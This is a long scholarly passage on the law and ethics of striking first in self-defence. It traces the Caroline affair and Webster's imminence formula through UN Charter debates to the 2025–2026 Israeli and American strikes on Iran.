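# Imminence, preemption and prevention: acting against threats that are not yet present

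## The Caroline case and the difference between preemption and prevention

Most legal systems, and most people's moral views, allow a person or a state to use force in self-defence, but usually only if an attack is under way or about to happen. Lawyers and philosophers call this condition imminence. It rules out a good deal of violence that people might otherwise call defensive, such as killing a neighbour who may turn dangerous next year, or bombing a country that may build a weapon within ten years. But some threats are easier to stop early, and a few may be impossible to stop late, so a strict rule about timing can require people to wait until it is too late to act effectively.

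The debate over the imminence condition developed around war, but philosophers also ask whether imminence should still be required when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Similar reasoning might cover acts that involve no weapons. For example, a society might accept some danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now because AI could help it prevent future pandemics or wars. In international law, discussions of timing tend to start from a small raid on the Niagara River in 1837 and one sentence that an American secretary of state wrote about it more than three years later.

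### The raid

In late 1837 a rebellion broke out against British rule in Canada. One of its leaders, William Lyon Mackenzie, failed to take Toronto in early December and fled to Buffalo, New York, where he received a hero's welcome. He promised American recruits 300 acres and 100 silver dollars each if he took over the government, according to Occelli's *"Sinking" the Caroline* (2003). With several hundred men he then occupied Navy Island, British territory in the Niagara River above the Falls. From there the rebels fired cannon at the Canadian shore, damaging a few houses and killing a horse.

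The United States was officially neutral but had little power to enforce neutrality among the excited population along the border. The rebels hired the Caroline, a small, privately owned American steamer, and on 29 December it carried men and munitions to the island from Schlosser, on the New York side. The local British commander, Colonel McNab, decided to destroy the ship while it was at Navy Island, as Kearley (1999) recounts in *Raising the Caroline*. By nightfall it had returned to Schlosser, but McNab's men attacked it there anyway, around midnight. Besides the crew, 23 Americans who had failed to find lodgings in town were aboard. The raiders set the ship on fire and let the current take it over the Falls.

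One American, Amos Durfee, certainly died. Kearley counts two dead, and some older accounts add a cabin boy known as Little Billy. Green (2019) notes in *Book Review: Destroying the Caroline* that the law professor Craig Forcese went through the archives for his book and could not establish that anyone else died in the fight.

### What Britain claimed

The first diplomatic exchanges did not settle the dispute. The American secretary of state, John Forsyth, demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, answered in February 1838 that the raiders had acted from a necessity of "self-defense and self-preservation". That May, well before the letter that made imminence famous, the American minister in London, Andrew Stevenson, objected that British forces had faced no imminent danger, so Britain could not plead self-defence. Green (2006), in *Docking the Caroline*, reports that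 the British foreign secretary took more than three years to reply.

In November 1840 the New York authorities arrested Alexander McLeod, a British subject from Canada, and charged him with murder and arson over the raid. Fox demanded his release in March 1841, arguing that the raid was a public act, so no individual could answer for it in an American court. He added that it was a justified use of force to defend British territory against "British rebels and American pirates" who had already invaded it. A New York jury later acquitted McLeod, but tensions were high before the verdict. Waxman (2018) writes in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that General Winfield Scott, a hero of the last war with Britain, put the chance of another war at 50 per cent in autumn 1841, though Forcese thinks this figure may be much too high.

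### Webster's formula

Daniel Webster, who had just become secretary of state, answered Fox on 24 April 1841. His letter appears in Webster's *Diplomatic and Official Papers* (1848). Webster accepted that nations have a right of self-defence, as individuals do, and that its extent depends on the circumstances. But the raiders had carried out a hostile act inside a country at peace, and for that he would accept "nothing less than a clear and absolute necessity". Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". (Many later writers print "of deliberation".)

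All of these words describe a single noun, necessity, which is part of why *Through the Looking Glass* (Oakley, 2020) treats imminence as relevant to the test but not decisive. A necessity is "instant" when the defender must act now, and it leaves "no moment for deliberation" when there is no time to think or consult first. It leaves "no choice of means" when nothing milder would work. "Overwhelming" most naturally means that the need is strong enough to override a neighbour's right to its own territory.

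Extra time mostly gives a defender other things to try, but the length of the warning doesn't settle whether there is an alternative to force. A person may have no way to escape even with a week's warning, or may be able to escape with only a second's. The English international lawyer John Westlake saw this difficulty in 1894. Occelli reports that Westlake accepted Webster's statement of the law except for "no moment for deliberation", which he thought an unnecessary condition when deliberation could only confirm that the act was right.

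In the next sentence of the letter, Webster set a limit on excess. Even if the necessity of the moment allowed the Canadian authorities to enter the United States at all, he wrote, Britain must show that they "did nothing unreasonable or excessive", because an act justified by necessity must stay within that necessity. Specifically, Britain had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, that the raiders could not wait for daylight or try to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing and holding the ship would not have been enough. Webster concluded that the United States could not believe that such a necessity had existed.

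Modern lawyers trace two requirements to the passage, necessity and proportionality. Proportionality matches the passage less closely than necessity does. Most people now understand it as a comparison between the harm a defender does and the harm the defence averts. Webster treated force as excessive if it went beyond what the defence required, and in his letter he did not directly weigh the lives at risk on the ship against the lives that destroying it might save.

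### Ashburton's answer

Lord Ashburton came to Washington in 1842 as a special envoy to settle this and several other disputes. Webster sent him an extract from the letter on 27 July. Ashburton replied the next day that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law" in the case. He wrote that respect for territory was the foundation of civilisation, but that a "strong, overpowering necessity" could suspend it for the shortest possible time. He asked Webster how long you must wait for the proper authorities to help if a man standing on ground you have no legal right to enter is striking you down with a weapon long enough to reach you.

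Ashburton then argued that the facts met Webster's test. The rebels had invaded on 16 December. By the 29th they had mounted twelve guns and were firing on the inhabitants of the opposite shore. Protests had achieved nothing, and an American militia regiment on a nearby island had not interfered. The Caroline was bringing the rebels more men and arms by the hour. The raiders chose the night because they expected it to cost the fewest lives, and they drew the burning ship into the stream to protect the people of Schlosser.

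The phrase about deliberation was the awkward one for Britain, because McNab had planned the raid. Ashburton answered that the plan had been to take the ship on the British side. He said the officer in charge did not discover that it was at the American shore until he came round the point of the island, and by then he had no time to deliberate. Ashburton also regretted that Britain had not explained and apologised at once. Webster replied on 6 August that the two sides agreed on the principles and differed only on whether the facts satisfied them. He added that the President would let the complaint drop.

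### Whether the two sides agreed on a rule

Waxman and Green largely accept that last letter's account, in which the two governments agreed on the law and disagreed on the facts. Occelli argues instead that Ashburton used the formula as a diplomatic ploy, because both he and Webster needed a settlement to avert a war, and Webster needed something to show to an angry public. On this view, Ashburton endorsed respect for territory, with an exception for overpowering necessity, but never accepted Webster's definition of imminence.

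The letters give this reading some support. When Ashburton quoted the whole formula, he presented it as Webster's, a description of the facts "which you say would alone justify this act", and then argued that Britain satisfied it anyway. A lawyer can do that without conceding the test. However, Green points out that states make all their legal claims partly for political reasons. Customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do from a sense of legal obligation, could not exist if political motives disqualified the evidence for it. Green seems right about motives, but Ashburton and Webster agreed at most on the formula's words about time. Ashburton was willing to say that a planned raid, thirteen days into an occupation, left no moment for deliberation, and Webster can hardly have meant the same thing by those words.

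Webster's standard also did not describe how states acted at the time. Governments claimed a vague and much wider right of "self-preservation". In 1817 the United States had itself sent forces into Spanish Florida and called this self-defence, although Green doubts that the invasion would have met the standard.

Scholars also dispute whether Webster meant to lay down a general standard. Kearley argues that he was talking only about raids into the territory of a state that had done no wrong. The printed correspondence is headed "Inviolability of National Territory", and Webster tied his demand to hostile acts inside a country at peace. The law of the time supports this reading. In 1841 a state needed no legal excuse to go to war, and certainly none to fight invaders on its own soil, so a general test of self-defence would have had very little use. Kearley adds that the general reading can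 produce absurd results. Under it, a country whose enemy seized an uninhabited region might have no right to resist, because the loss did not threaten its existence and the need to fight back was neither instant nor overwhelming.

Green calls the inference about Webster's intention tenuous, since we can only guess at it, but grants that Webster was focused on the incident in front of him. Kearley has the stronger argument about the 1841 letter. By August 1842 Webster was writing a little more broadly, about limits on any "exceptions growing out of the great law of self-defense", but he still meant exceptions to the rule against violating a neighbour's territory.

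Forcese's research raises a further problem with citing the Caroline as the leading case on striking first. The case is the source of the best-known test for using force before an attack, but the attack had probably begun before the raid. Navy Island was Canadian and the rebels had been shelling the mainland, so Britain was already under attack when the raiders set out. Waxman, who admits he described the case wrongly in the past, agrees with Forcese that the raid is best seen as an effort to weaken an attack that was weeks old. Green's review suggests that the raid could still be called partly anticipatory, because the ship had docked for the night and the next attack had not yet begun, but he finds this less credible than he once did.

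### How the formula became a general standard

For about a century the Caroline case had little influence. Kearley found that American writers of the period discussed it in their treatises under the rights of neutral states and British writers under self-preservation, and that both treated it as a matter of entering another state's territory. The case had even less effect on state practice. In 1923 Italy bombed and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in response to an assassination, and the council of ambassadors that handled the dispute held the occupation lawful without asking whether it was proportionate.

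Forcese points out in *Banning War*, a chapter of his history, that self-defence was a minor legal category while war itself was legal. Once states began to outlaw war, they had to say what the exception for self-defence covered, and they could draw on Webster's sentence. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings wrote that the Caroline case had changed self-defence "from a political excuse to a legal doctrine". Kearley stresses that Jennings was writing about intervention in another country's territory, but many who quoted him left that out.

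The Nuremberg trial gave Webster's formula a much larger role. The defence argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 because it expected the Allies to use the country against it. The Tribunal tested this plea against the formula and rejected it. Georg Schwarzenberger, an international lawyer writing in 1947, concluded that a state can plead self-defence only if it shows an instant and overwhelming necessity. Kearley notes that the case still concerned entry into another state, so it was close to Webster's subject. But the judges went beyond that subject by applying the formula to a full invasion by a national army and to a claim about an attack that had not begun.

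According to Kearley, treatises first presented the formula as a test for self-defence in general in the 1960s, and the practice became common in the 1990s. By then Article 51 of the United Nations Charter had preserved a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers were looking to older custom to define its limits. Green concludes that the formula is not itself the law today but remains useful for understanding it. A statement of this kind becomes custom when states later accept it, and on that view the weaknesses of the original episode matter less than they first appear to.

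### Defence, preemption and prevention

Defence, preemption and prevention differ in how early the defender acts. Defence, in the narrow sense, is force used against an attack that has begun. Canadian gunners who fired back at the battery on Navy Island, for example, would have been defending.

Preemption is the use of force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. Occelli quotes an example from the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who influenced American lawyers of Webster's time. A stranger in a forest takes aim at me. I am not yet certain that he wants to kill me, but no reasonable person would say that I must let him fire to find out.

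Prevention is the use of force, or some other harmful action, against a threat that people expect but that is not imminent. In 1807 Britain attacked the fleet at Copenhagen and bombarded the city because it feared that Napoleon would launch an attack from Denmark. The British government called the attack necessary for the nation's preservation. Britain could point only to a forecast of what Napoleon would do, whereas Vattel's traveller can point to something the stranger is doing. This difference in evidence explains much of the suspicion of prevention.

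Two further terms are common in arguments for prevention. A closing window is the claim that a threat can be stopped now but not later. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a million lives counts as an expected loss of ten thousand.

Usage varies. Official documents often call prevention "preemption". The best-known example is the 2002 National Security Strategy, in which the United States promised to act preemptively even where the time and place of an enemy's attack remained uncertain. Lawyers call defensive force before an attack begins "anticipatory self-defence", but they draw its boundaries differently. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, distinguishes anticipatory, preemptive and preventative self-defence. Green uses "preventative self-defence" for any force before an attack has started,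 whether or not the attack is imminent.

### Harming an attacker and harming a bystander

Whether defensive force is acceptable depends on who gets hurt and how badly, as well as on timing. Ashburton's man with the long weapon can illustrate this too. In a suburban version of the example, he stands in a garden, leans over the fence and swings a heavy pole at the head of the householder next door. The woman who owns the garden doesn't know he is there.

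The householder may hit him, subject to two conditions. The first is necessity, meaning that no less harmful act would avert the threat. If stepping indoors would avert it, the householder must do that instead. The second is proportionality, meaning that the harm done in defence is not excessive compared with the harm averted. The householder may not shoot someone to avoid a bruise. But if the blow would kill, and breaking the man's arm is the least harmful way to stop it, then breaking his arm does not wrong him. He is liable, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost the right not to be harmed in defence.

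Suppose next that the householder can reach him only by breaking the owner's gate. The owner has done nothing to make her liable to harm, but most people would still allow it, because a broken gate is trivial beside a death. This is a lesser-evil justification, which permits harm to people who are not liable because it averts far greater harm. The person harmed is usually still owed something, in this case a new gate. Now suppose the owner is standing in the way, and the householder can get through only by breaking her arm. The attacker had to bear the same injury, and the same life is at stake, yet this case is much harder. If the only way through would kill her, most people would refuse, since one innocent death is not a lesser evil than another.

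The Caroline raid mixed the two kinds of harm. The rebels had made themselves liable by shelling the shore. But the United States as a state had attacked nobody, and some of the people sleeping on the ship because they had no lodgings may have had no part in the invasion. The International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law, has twice described the case as one of necessity and not self-defence. In 1980 it reasoned, in a passage Green quotes, that Webster's test did not depend on any wrongful act by the state whose territory the raiders entered. Morally, this makes the violation of American soil more like the broken gate than the broken arm. Ashburton's regret over the missing apology fits that reading, since people do not normally owe an attacker an apology for stopping the attack.

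## When international law allows force before an attack

When Webster and Ashburton settled their dispute in 1842, a state could still lawfully start a war. The United Nations Charter ended that freedom in 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, with two main exceptions. First, the Security Council, a body of fifteen states in which five permanent members hold a veto, can authorise force. Second, Article 51 protects "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" ("collective" means that one state helps to defend another), but adds the condition "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, so a government that strikes first usually has to put its legal reasons in writing.

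Lawyers disagree about whether a state that sees an attack coming may use force first. Some hold that it must wait until an armed attack has occurred. Others hold that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an older right to act against an imminent attack. A smaller group also requires an imminent attack, but counts an attack as imminent once the defender has reached its last opportunity to stop it, even if nobody knows when the attack would come.

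### Waiting for the attack

The best argument for waiting until an attack occurs rests on how the UN Charter divides responsibility between states and the Security Council. Article 2(4) bans threats as well as force, so the drafters plainly had threats in mind, yet Article 51 mentions only attacks. Article 39 gives the Council the job of dealing with threats to the peace. On this reading, individual states may respond to an attack but must leave earlier dangers to the Council, and a right to strike first would return to each government a judgement that the Charter took away. Waiting also makes a claim of self-defence easier to check, because outsiders can usually find out whether missiles have landed but rarely what another government was about to do.

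In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, expressly took no view on the use of force against an imminent attack, noting that neither country had raised the question. Supporters of the strict reading still often cite the judgment. Even Nicholas Tsagourias, who defends a much wider right to use force in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), counts it on the strict side.

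The obvious difficulty is that Vattel's traveller would have to let the stranger in the forest shoot first. In *War, Aggression and Self-Defence*, the Israeli international lawyer Yoram Dinstein tried to remove most of this difficulty. He accepted that Article 51 requires an armed attack, but argued that an attack can begin before the first shot, once the attacker has committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way. His example was the Japanese carrier fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941. If the American navy had found and sunk the carriers at sea, Dinstein argued, it would have been responding to an attack that Japan had already started. He called this "interceptive" self-defence.

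Interception can come earlier or later than preemption. The Japanese carriers sailed on 26 November, eleven days before they attacked Pearl Harbor, so the Americans could have intercepted them before the attack was imminent in the everyday sense. But an army waiting at a border without orders may be only hours from attacking and not yet committed to it. Even a committed attacker may be able to turn back. The Japanese fleet had instructions to do so if negotiations with Washington succeeded, which is presumably why Dinstein asked only that the commitment look irrevocable.

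### An older right against imminent attack

Those who think a state may act before an armed attack usually stress the word "inherent". If the right of self-defence existed before the Charter, and the Charter does not impair it, then an armed attack may be only the clearest case for using it. An article in *JUSTICE* (2026), the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, collects older authorities for this view. The British lawyer Derek Bowett, for example, wrote in 1958 that the right had always been anticipatory, and that no state can be expected to await a first blow that "may well destroy the state's capacity for further resistance".

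Bowett's practical argument is better than his historical one. Kearley's research suggests that hardly anyone treated the Caroline formula as a general test of self-defence before the 1940s, so it is hard to show that the drafters of the Charter meant to preserve it. If "inherent" preserved everything that states had claimed before 1945, it would also preserve the old right of self-preservation, and the condition about an armed attack would have no effect. The better argument for Bowett's reading is that many governments and lawyers have since come to accept it.

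After the Iraq war had split the Security Council, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which reported in December 2004. The panel called the wording of Article 51 restrictive, but said that under long-established law a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. For threats that are real but not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, the panel said that a government with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should put them to the Security Council. If the Council refuses, the panel wrote, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to return to the military option.

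This last step overlooks the possibility that a defender will lose the ability to stop an attack before the attack is imminent. A weapons programme might be two years from a usable bomb but two months from moving into a mountain where no airstrike could reach it. The panel could reply that such cases are rare and easy to invent, and that a rule has to work for every state. That may well be right, but it's a different argument from saying that the problem cannot arise.

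Annan's own report, *In Larger Freedom*, followed in March 2005. He wrote that lawyers had long recognised that Article 51 covers an imminent attack, and he left "latent" threats to the Security Council, which may use force preventively. Neither document was legally binding. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than a hundred member states, answered that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret Article 51. At the World Summit that September, governments agreed that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats, but they did not say whether a state may act before an attack.

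Tsagourias nevertheless sees a widespread consensus among scholars and states that a state may use force against an imminent attack. Given the Non-Aligned reply, this overstates the agreement among states, though it is probably fair for many Western governments and their lawyers. There is more agreement about where the right ends. In June 2025, Middle East Eye quoted the international lawyer Marko Milanovic as saying that most of his colleagues consider force against a merely anticipated future attack "legally untenable".

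### Imminence as the last opportunity

The third reading addresses the problem of the closing window without allowing prevention in general. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, proposed a test in 2003 and restated it in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The attacker must be irrevocably committed to attacking and capable of doing so, and the defender must be at the last point at which it can still defend itself effectively. Schmitt also says that the attack must be "almost certainly going to occur". If any of the three conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and unlawful unless the Security Council authorises it.

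Schmitt argues from the purpose of the timing rule. Lawyers traditionally made a state wait until just before the attack because waiting gives diplomacy the longest possible chance. But if waiting longer would make defence impossible, the rule defeats the right of self-defence. This reasoning gained support after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2012 the American attorney general, Eric Holder, said that the President need not wait until the precise time, place and manner of a terrorist attack become clear.

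Later that year Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups. His eighth principle lists what a government should consider when it decides whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
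- the likely scale of the attack and of the harm if nobody acts
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

A government can conclude that an attack is imminent without specific evidence of where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, but it needs "a reasonable and objective basis" for that conclusion. According to Tsagourias, Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted this approach.

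Schmitt's and Bethlehem's tests look similar but can lead to different conclusions. Schmitt sets conditions that must all be met, so even a very large threat does not qualify if the adversary has not committed to attacking. Bethlehem gives factors to weigh, so a government could argue that a grave enough attack counts as imminent even if it is not very likely. The Chatham House Principles, which a group of lawyers drew up in Britain in 2005, also list the gravity of the attack, but they add the risk of misjudging the danger, which Bethlehem does not list separately.

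Bethlehem wrote about armed groups, which hide, move and often have no territory to lose. It's much less clear that his factors should apply to a state, which others can watch, negotiate with and deter. Some lawyers also doubt that the wider test differs much from the Bush administration's doctrine of 2002. *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts that in 2016 the American law professor Jack Goldsmith called the US government's latest version of the test virtually equivalent to that doctrine, while Bethlehem insisted that there was a big difference.

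### The Six-Day War and the killing of Soleimani

Textbooks often give the Six-Day War as the best example of a lawful first strike. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai, expelled the UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On the morning of 5 June Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Dinstein classed Israel's strike as interception. He argued that no single Egyptian step was an armed attack, but that the steps together showed Egypt was bent on one.

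The steps show hostility, but they are weaker evidence of an imminent attack than a fleet that has sailed with orders to bomb a harbour. American intelligence judged in late May that Egypt was not about to attack. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that President Nasser was really about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Neither the American assessment nor Begin's statement settles what Israel could reasonably have believed on 5 June, with its reserves mobilised and its neighbours' armies on several borders.

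The 1967 war is also a weak precedent for preemption because Israel did not ask the Security Council to recognise a right to strike first. Its ambassador reported on 5 June that Egyptian forces had moved against Israel that morning, and Israel later relied heavily on the argument that Egypt's blockade was an act of war. The Council called for a ceasefire without blaming either side, and the Soviet Union tried and failed to have Israel condemned. Many states evidently sympathised with Israel, but they did not have to decide whether preemption was lawful, because Israel had claimed to be answering an attack.

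The United States changed its argument in a similar way after it killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, with a drone at Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020. President Trump said that Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister" attacks. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then said that the government did not know precisely when or where they would have happened. Such attacks could count as imminent only under the last-opportunity reading. But in its report to the Security Council five days after the strike, the United States relied on an escalating series of past attacks by Iran and the militias it supported, and on the need to deter more.

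Past attacks can justify force if they belong to a series that is still going on. If the series is over, a strike looks more like a reprisal, which the UN Charter forbids. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq in 2020, Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, concluded that the United States had shown no imminent threat and that the killing was unlawful. Iraq protested that the strike had violated its sovereignty. Iran fired missiles at Iraqi bases that housed American troops and, like the United States, cited Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defense.

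### Israel's strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and nuclear scientists. In a letter of 17 June to the Security Council, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, wrote of an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. He said that Iran had secretly accelerated its work on a weapon, planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years and had already fired hundreds at Israel in 2024. He wrote that diplomacy had failed and that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

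Schmitt's test concerns the last chance to stop an attack, but Sa'ar described the last chance to stop a state from getting a weapon that it might later use in one. Israel's Foreign Ministry seems to have noticed this difference. In its longer paper, *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), the ministry denied that the operation was "preventive self-defence" or a response solely to the imminent acquisition of nuclear weapons. It wrote that Israel had acted to stop a regime that was close to both obtaining and deploying such weapons as part of a programme to destroy Israel.

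Three days after the first strikes, Schmitt applied his own conditions to them. On commitment, he pointed to Iranian leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction, and argued that the side that makes such threats should bear the risk of others taking them seriously. On capability, nobody claimed that Iran had a bomb, and the American director of national intelligence had said in March that it was not building one. But the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had said in April that Iran could have a weapon in "a matter of months, not years". Schmitt thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran would probably soon acquire, since Iran could hide a finished weapon underground. He found it harder to say whether the window for acting was closing, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June.

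He concluded that the strikes failed the traditional test of timing. Under the last-opportunity test, there was a respectable argument that they were lawful, but it required a somewhat liberal interpretation of each condition, and there was also a respectable argument that they were unlawful. Tsagourias was more confident that Israel had acted lawfully. He stressed the scale of a nuclear attack and the pattern of attacks by Iran and its allies, and argued that a right of self-defence would be meaningless if it began only after a nuclear strike.

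Milanovic, by contrast, called the operation "almost certainly illegal". An analysis on the German Völkerrechtsblog found that even the last-opportunity reading was not met, because Israel had offered no concrete evidence that Iran had decided on a nuclear attack or that the last chance to prevent one had come. This seems to be the better view on the public evidence. The case for the strikes depends on Iran finishing a weapon, using it against Israel, and being unstoppable later by any other means. If a government is 70 per cent sure of each of these, and the three are independent, it should be only about 34 per cent sure of all three, which is far from almost certain. A defender of the strikes could answer that a 34 per cent chance of annihilation is far too high to accept. That may be so, but it is an argument for prevention and does not show that an attack was imminent.

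American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. In a letter of 27 June, the US Mission to the UN described the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel and said that peaceful measures had been exhausted. The reaction in the Security Council was mostly cool. According to an analysis on Just Security, an American law and policy site, several members said at an emergency meeting that Israel's attack was illegal, and others urged a return to diplomacy.

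### An ongoing conflict instead of an imminent attack

Israel's Foreign Ministry argued mainly that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, so Israel did not need a fresh justification for a new operation. Its argument from imminence was secondary. Dinstein had held a similar view, that a state that has lawfully gone to war in self-defence may fight until the enemy is no longer a military threat. In 2025 two American lawyers, Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, argued in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the conflict had been under way since at least April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel.

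This makes some sense, since nobody expects an army in the middle of a war to prove before each battle that the enemy is about to attack. But most lawyers separate the rules on starting to use force from the rules on how to fight, and the existence of a conflict matters mainly for the latter. Schmitt agrees that Israel and Iran had long been at war, yet he would reassess necessity and proportionality when the nature of a conflict changes significantly after a relative lull. He thinks the strikes on the nuclear sites were such a change.

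The argument became much more important on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian negotiators had just held a third round of talks through Oman, and officials were preparing more in Vienna. The UN's summary of that day's Security Council meeting, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*, records that the American delegate spoke of a "grave and mounting danger". Iran's delegate rejected the claim of an imminent threat and said that his country would now use its own right of self-defence.

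American officials at first gave several reasons for attacking Iran. Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to strike Iran, that Iran would then hit American bases, and that the United States had to act before that happened. Eliav Lieblich rejects Rubio's argument in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). He imagines that Isabella is about to attack Ira, who threatens to shoot Usa if Isabella does. If Usa has nothing to do with Isabella's plan, she might have a claim to stop Ira first. But if Usa is helping Isabella, or could dissuade her, she must try to dissuade her before she may harm Ira. The United States had planned the attack with Israel for months, so Rubio's argument fails even if his prediction about Iran was correct.

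By 10 March 2026, when the US Mission to the UN wrote to the Security Council, the government had settled on the argument that the operation was the latest stage of an ongoing conflict with Iran. The Mission said that any analysis of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the 1979 embassy hostage-taking. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave the full argument on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that Iran and its partners had attacked American forces more than a hundred times between 2021 and 2024, and that Iran had fired missiles at Israel. He argued that the June 2025 ceasefire was only a pause, since nobody had declared or agreed an end to hostilities. He wrote that a state in a continuing conflict need not keep reassessing imminence, necessity and proportionality.

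Rubinstein stated that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". But he kept the last-opportunity argument available, writing in a footnote that the last effective chance to defend a population from a nuclear attack would come before a hostile regime obtains the weapon. He also cited Bethlehem's principles on armed groups to support a flexible test for states.

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, answered in *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) that Trump himself had announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war, and that in October the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. Both of Iran's missile barrages against Israel in 2024 had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian targets or allies, so it was not obvious who had attacked whom. Rubinstein also relied on a speech about armed groups, but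 its author, Brian Egan, said only that a state need not reassess imminence before every action, not that necessity and proportionality lapse. Finucane's most effective point is that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and hardly anyone thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful.

Some lawyers who had been open to Israel's case for the June 2025 strikes rejected its case for the 2026 operation. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen had accepted that the June strikes belonged to an ongoing war. They write in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) that the later ceasefires and the June strikes' damage to the nuclear programme make the new operation much harder to justify. They report that Schmitt, who had considered one justification possible in June, and two colleagues saw no similar justification for the new operation. Milanovic told Middle East Eye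 that no Iranian attack had been imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding". A few lawyers defended the war, for example in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), which Duke University published.

A ceasefire paused the war on 8 April, but the United States struck Iranian air defences near the Strait of Hormuz in June. Iran attacked American bases in reply, again citing Article 51, according to *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026). In *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), which the Israeli military last updated in September, Israel still maintains that the operation was part of a conflict Iran had waged for years, not the start of a new one.

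### What the practice has changed

Custom needs the acceptance of states in general, and a new reading of a treaty needs something close to agreement among its parties, so one state's claim to have acted lawfully does not by itself make a rule. The International Court of Justice explained in the Nicaragua case that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception already in the law, its defence confirms the rule, whether or not the facts support that defence. If the exception is new, the state's appeal to it can begin to change the law, but only if other states accept the exception in principle.

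By this measure, the last-opportunity reading has gained less from the Iran case than one might expect. Israel put it to the Security Council in 2025 and won little open support for it as law. In 2026 the United States expressly declined to rely on imminence, and Israel again gave the existing conflict as its first justification. The two governments with the most to gain from a wider definition of imminence preferred an argument that did not depend on it. They have still put the last-opportunity reading on the official record in a case about a state rather than an armed group, and other governments can now cite it.

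The argument from an ongoing conflict may matter more than a wider definition of imminence, which still requires a government to explain what attack it feared and why it could not wait. If other states come to accept that an old conflict removes this duty, a government with a long-standing enemy could freely choose when to attack. Finucane points out that, on the usual view, the capture of a single soldier is enough to create an international armed conflict. So far there is no sign that states in general accept the argument.

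Their reactions in 2026 were mild. Shany and Cohen report that Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, while Spain and Italy rejected its legality and China and Russia condemned it. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister said the way the attack was carried out did not comply with the norms, but called the attack justified for global security. In March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says 136 countries co-sponsored. It condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours, and the Center for Israel Education notes that it affirmed those countries' right of self-defence. That is the least controversial use of Article 51, because those countries had already been attacked.

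Such support does little to change the legal rule. Merz avoided the legal question, and the Belgian minister came close to saying that the attack was unlawful but worthwhile. Shany and Cohen call this attitude "illegal but legitimate" and compare it with Western views of the Kosovo intervention. They also see signs of a return to the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation. They consider this dangerous because any state could abuse that right, though they blame the Security Council for leaving Israel to face the Iranian threat largely alone. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to them, treats the war as a clear violation of the Charter and objects to the suggestion that the law should adapt to it. The reply is right about what the law is, since hardly any government has said that Article 51 permits a state to use force against a threat that is not imminent. But governments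 can weaken a rule by no longer objecting when others break it, and in 2026 several states that usually defend this rule chose not to defend it.

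## Why an imminent attack might be required in its own right

Many lawyers treat the imminence rule as a rough test of whether force is necessary, because a defender with more time usually has other options. If that is its only purpose, a defender who can prove necessity in some other way doesn't need to show that an attack is imminent.

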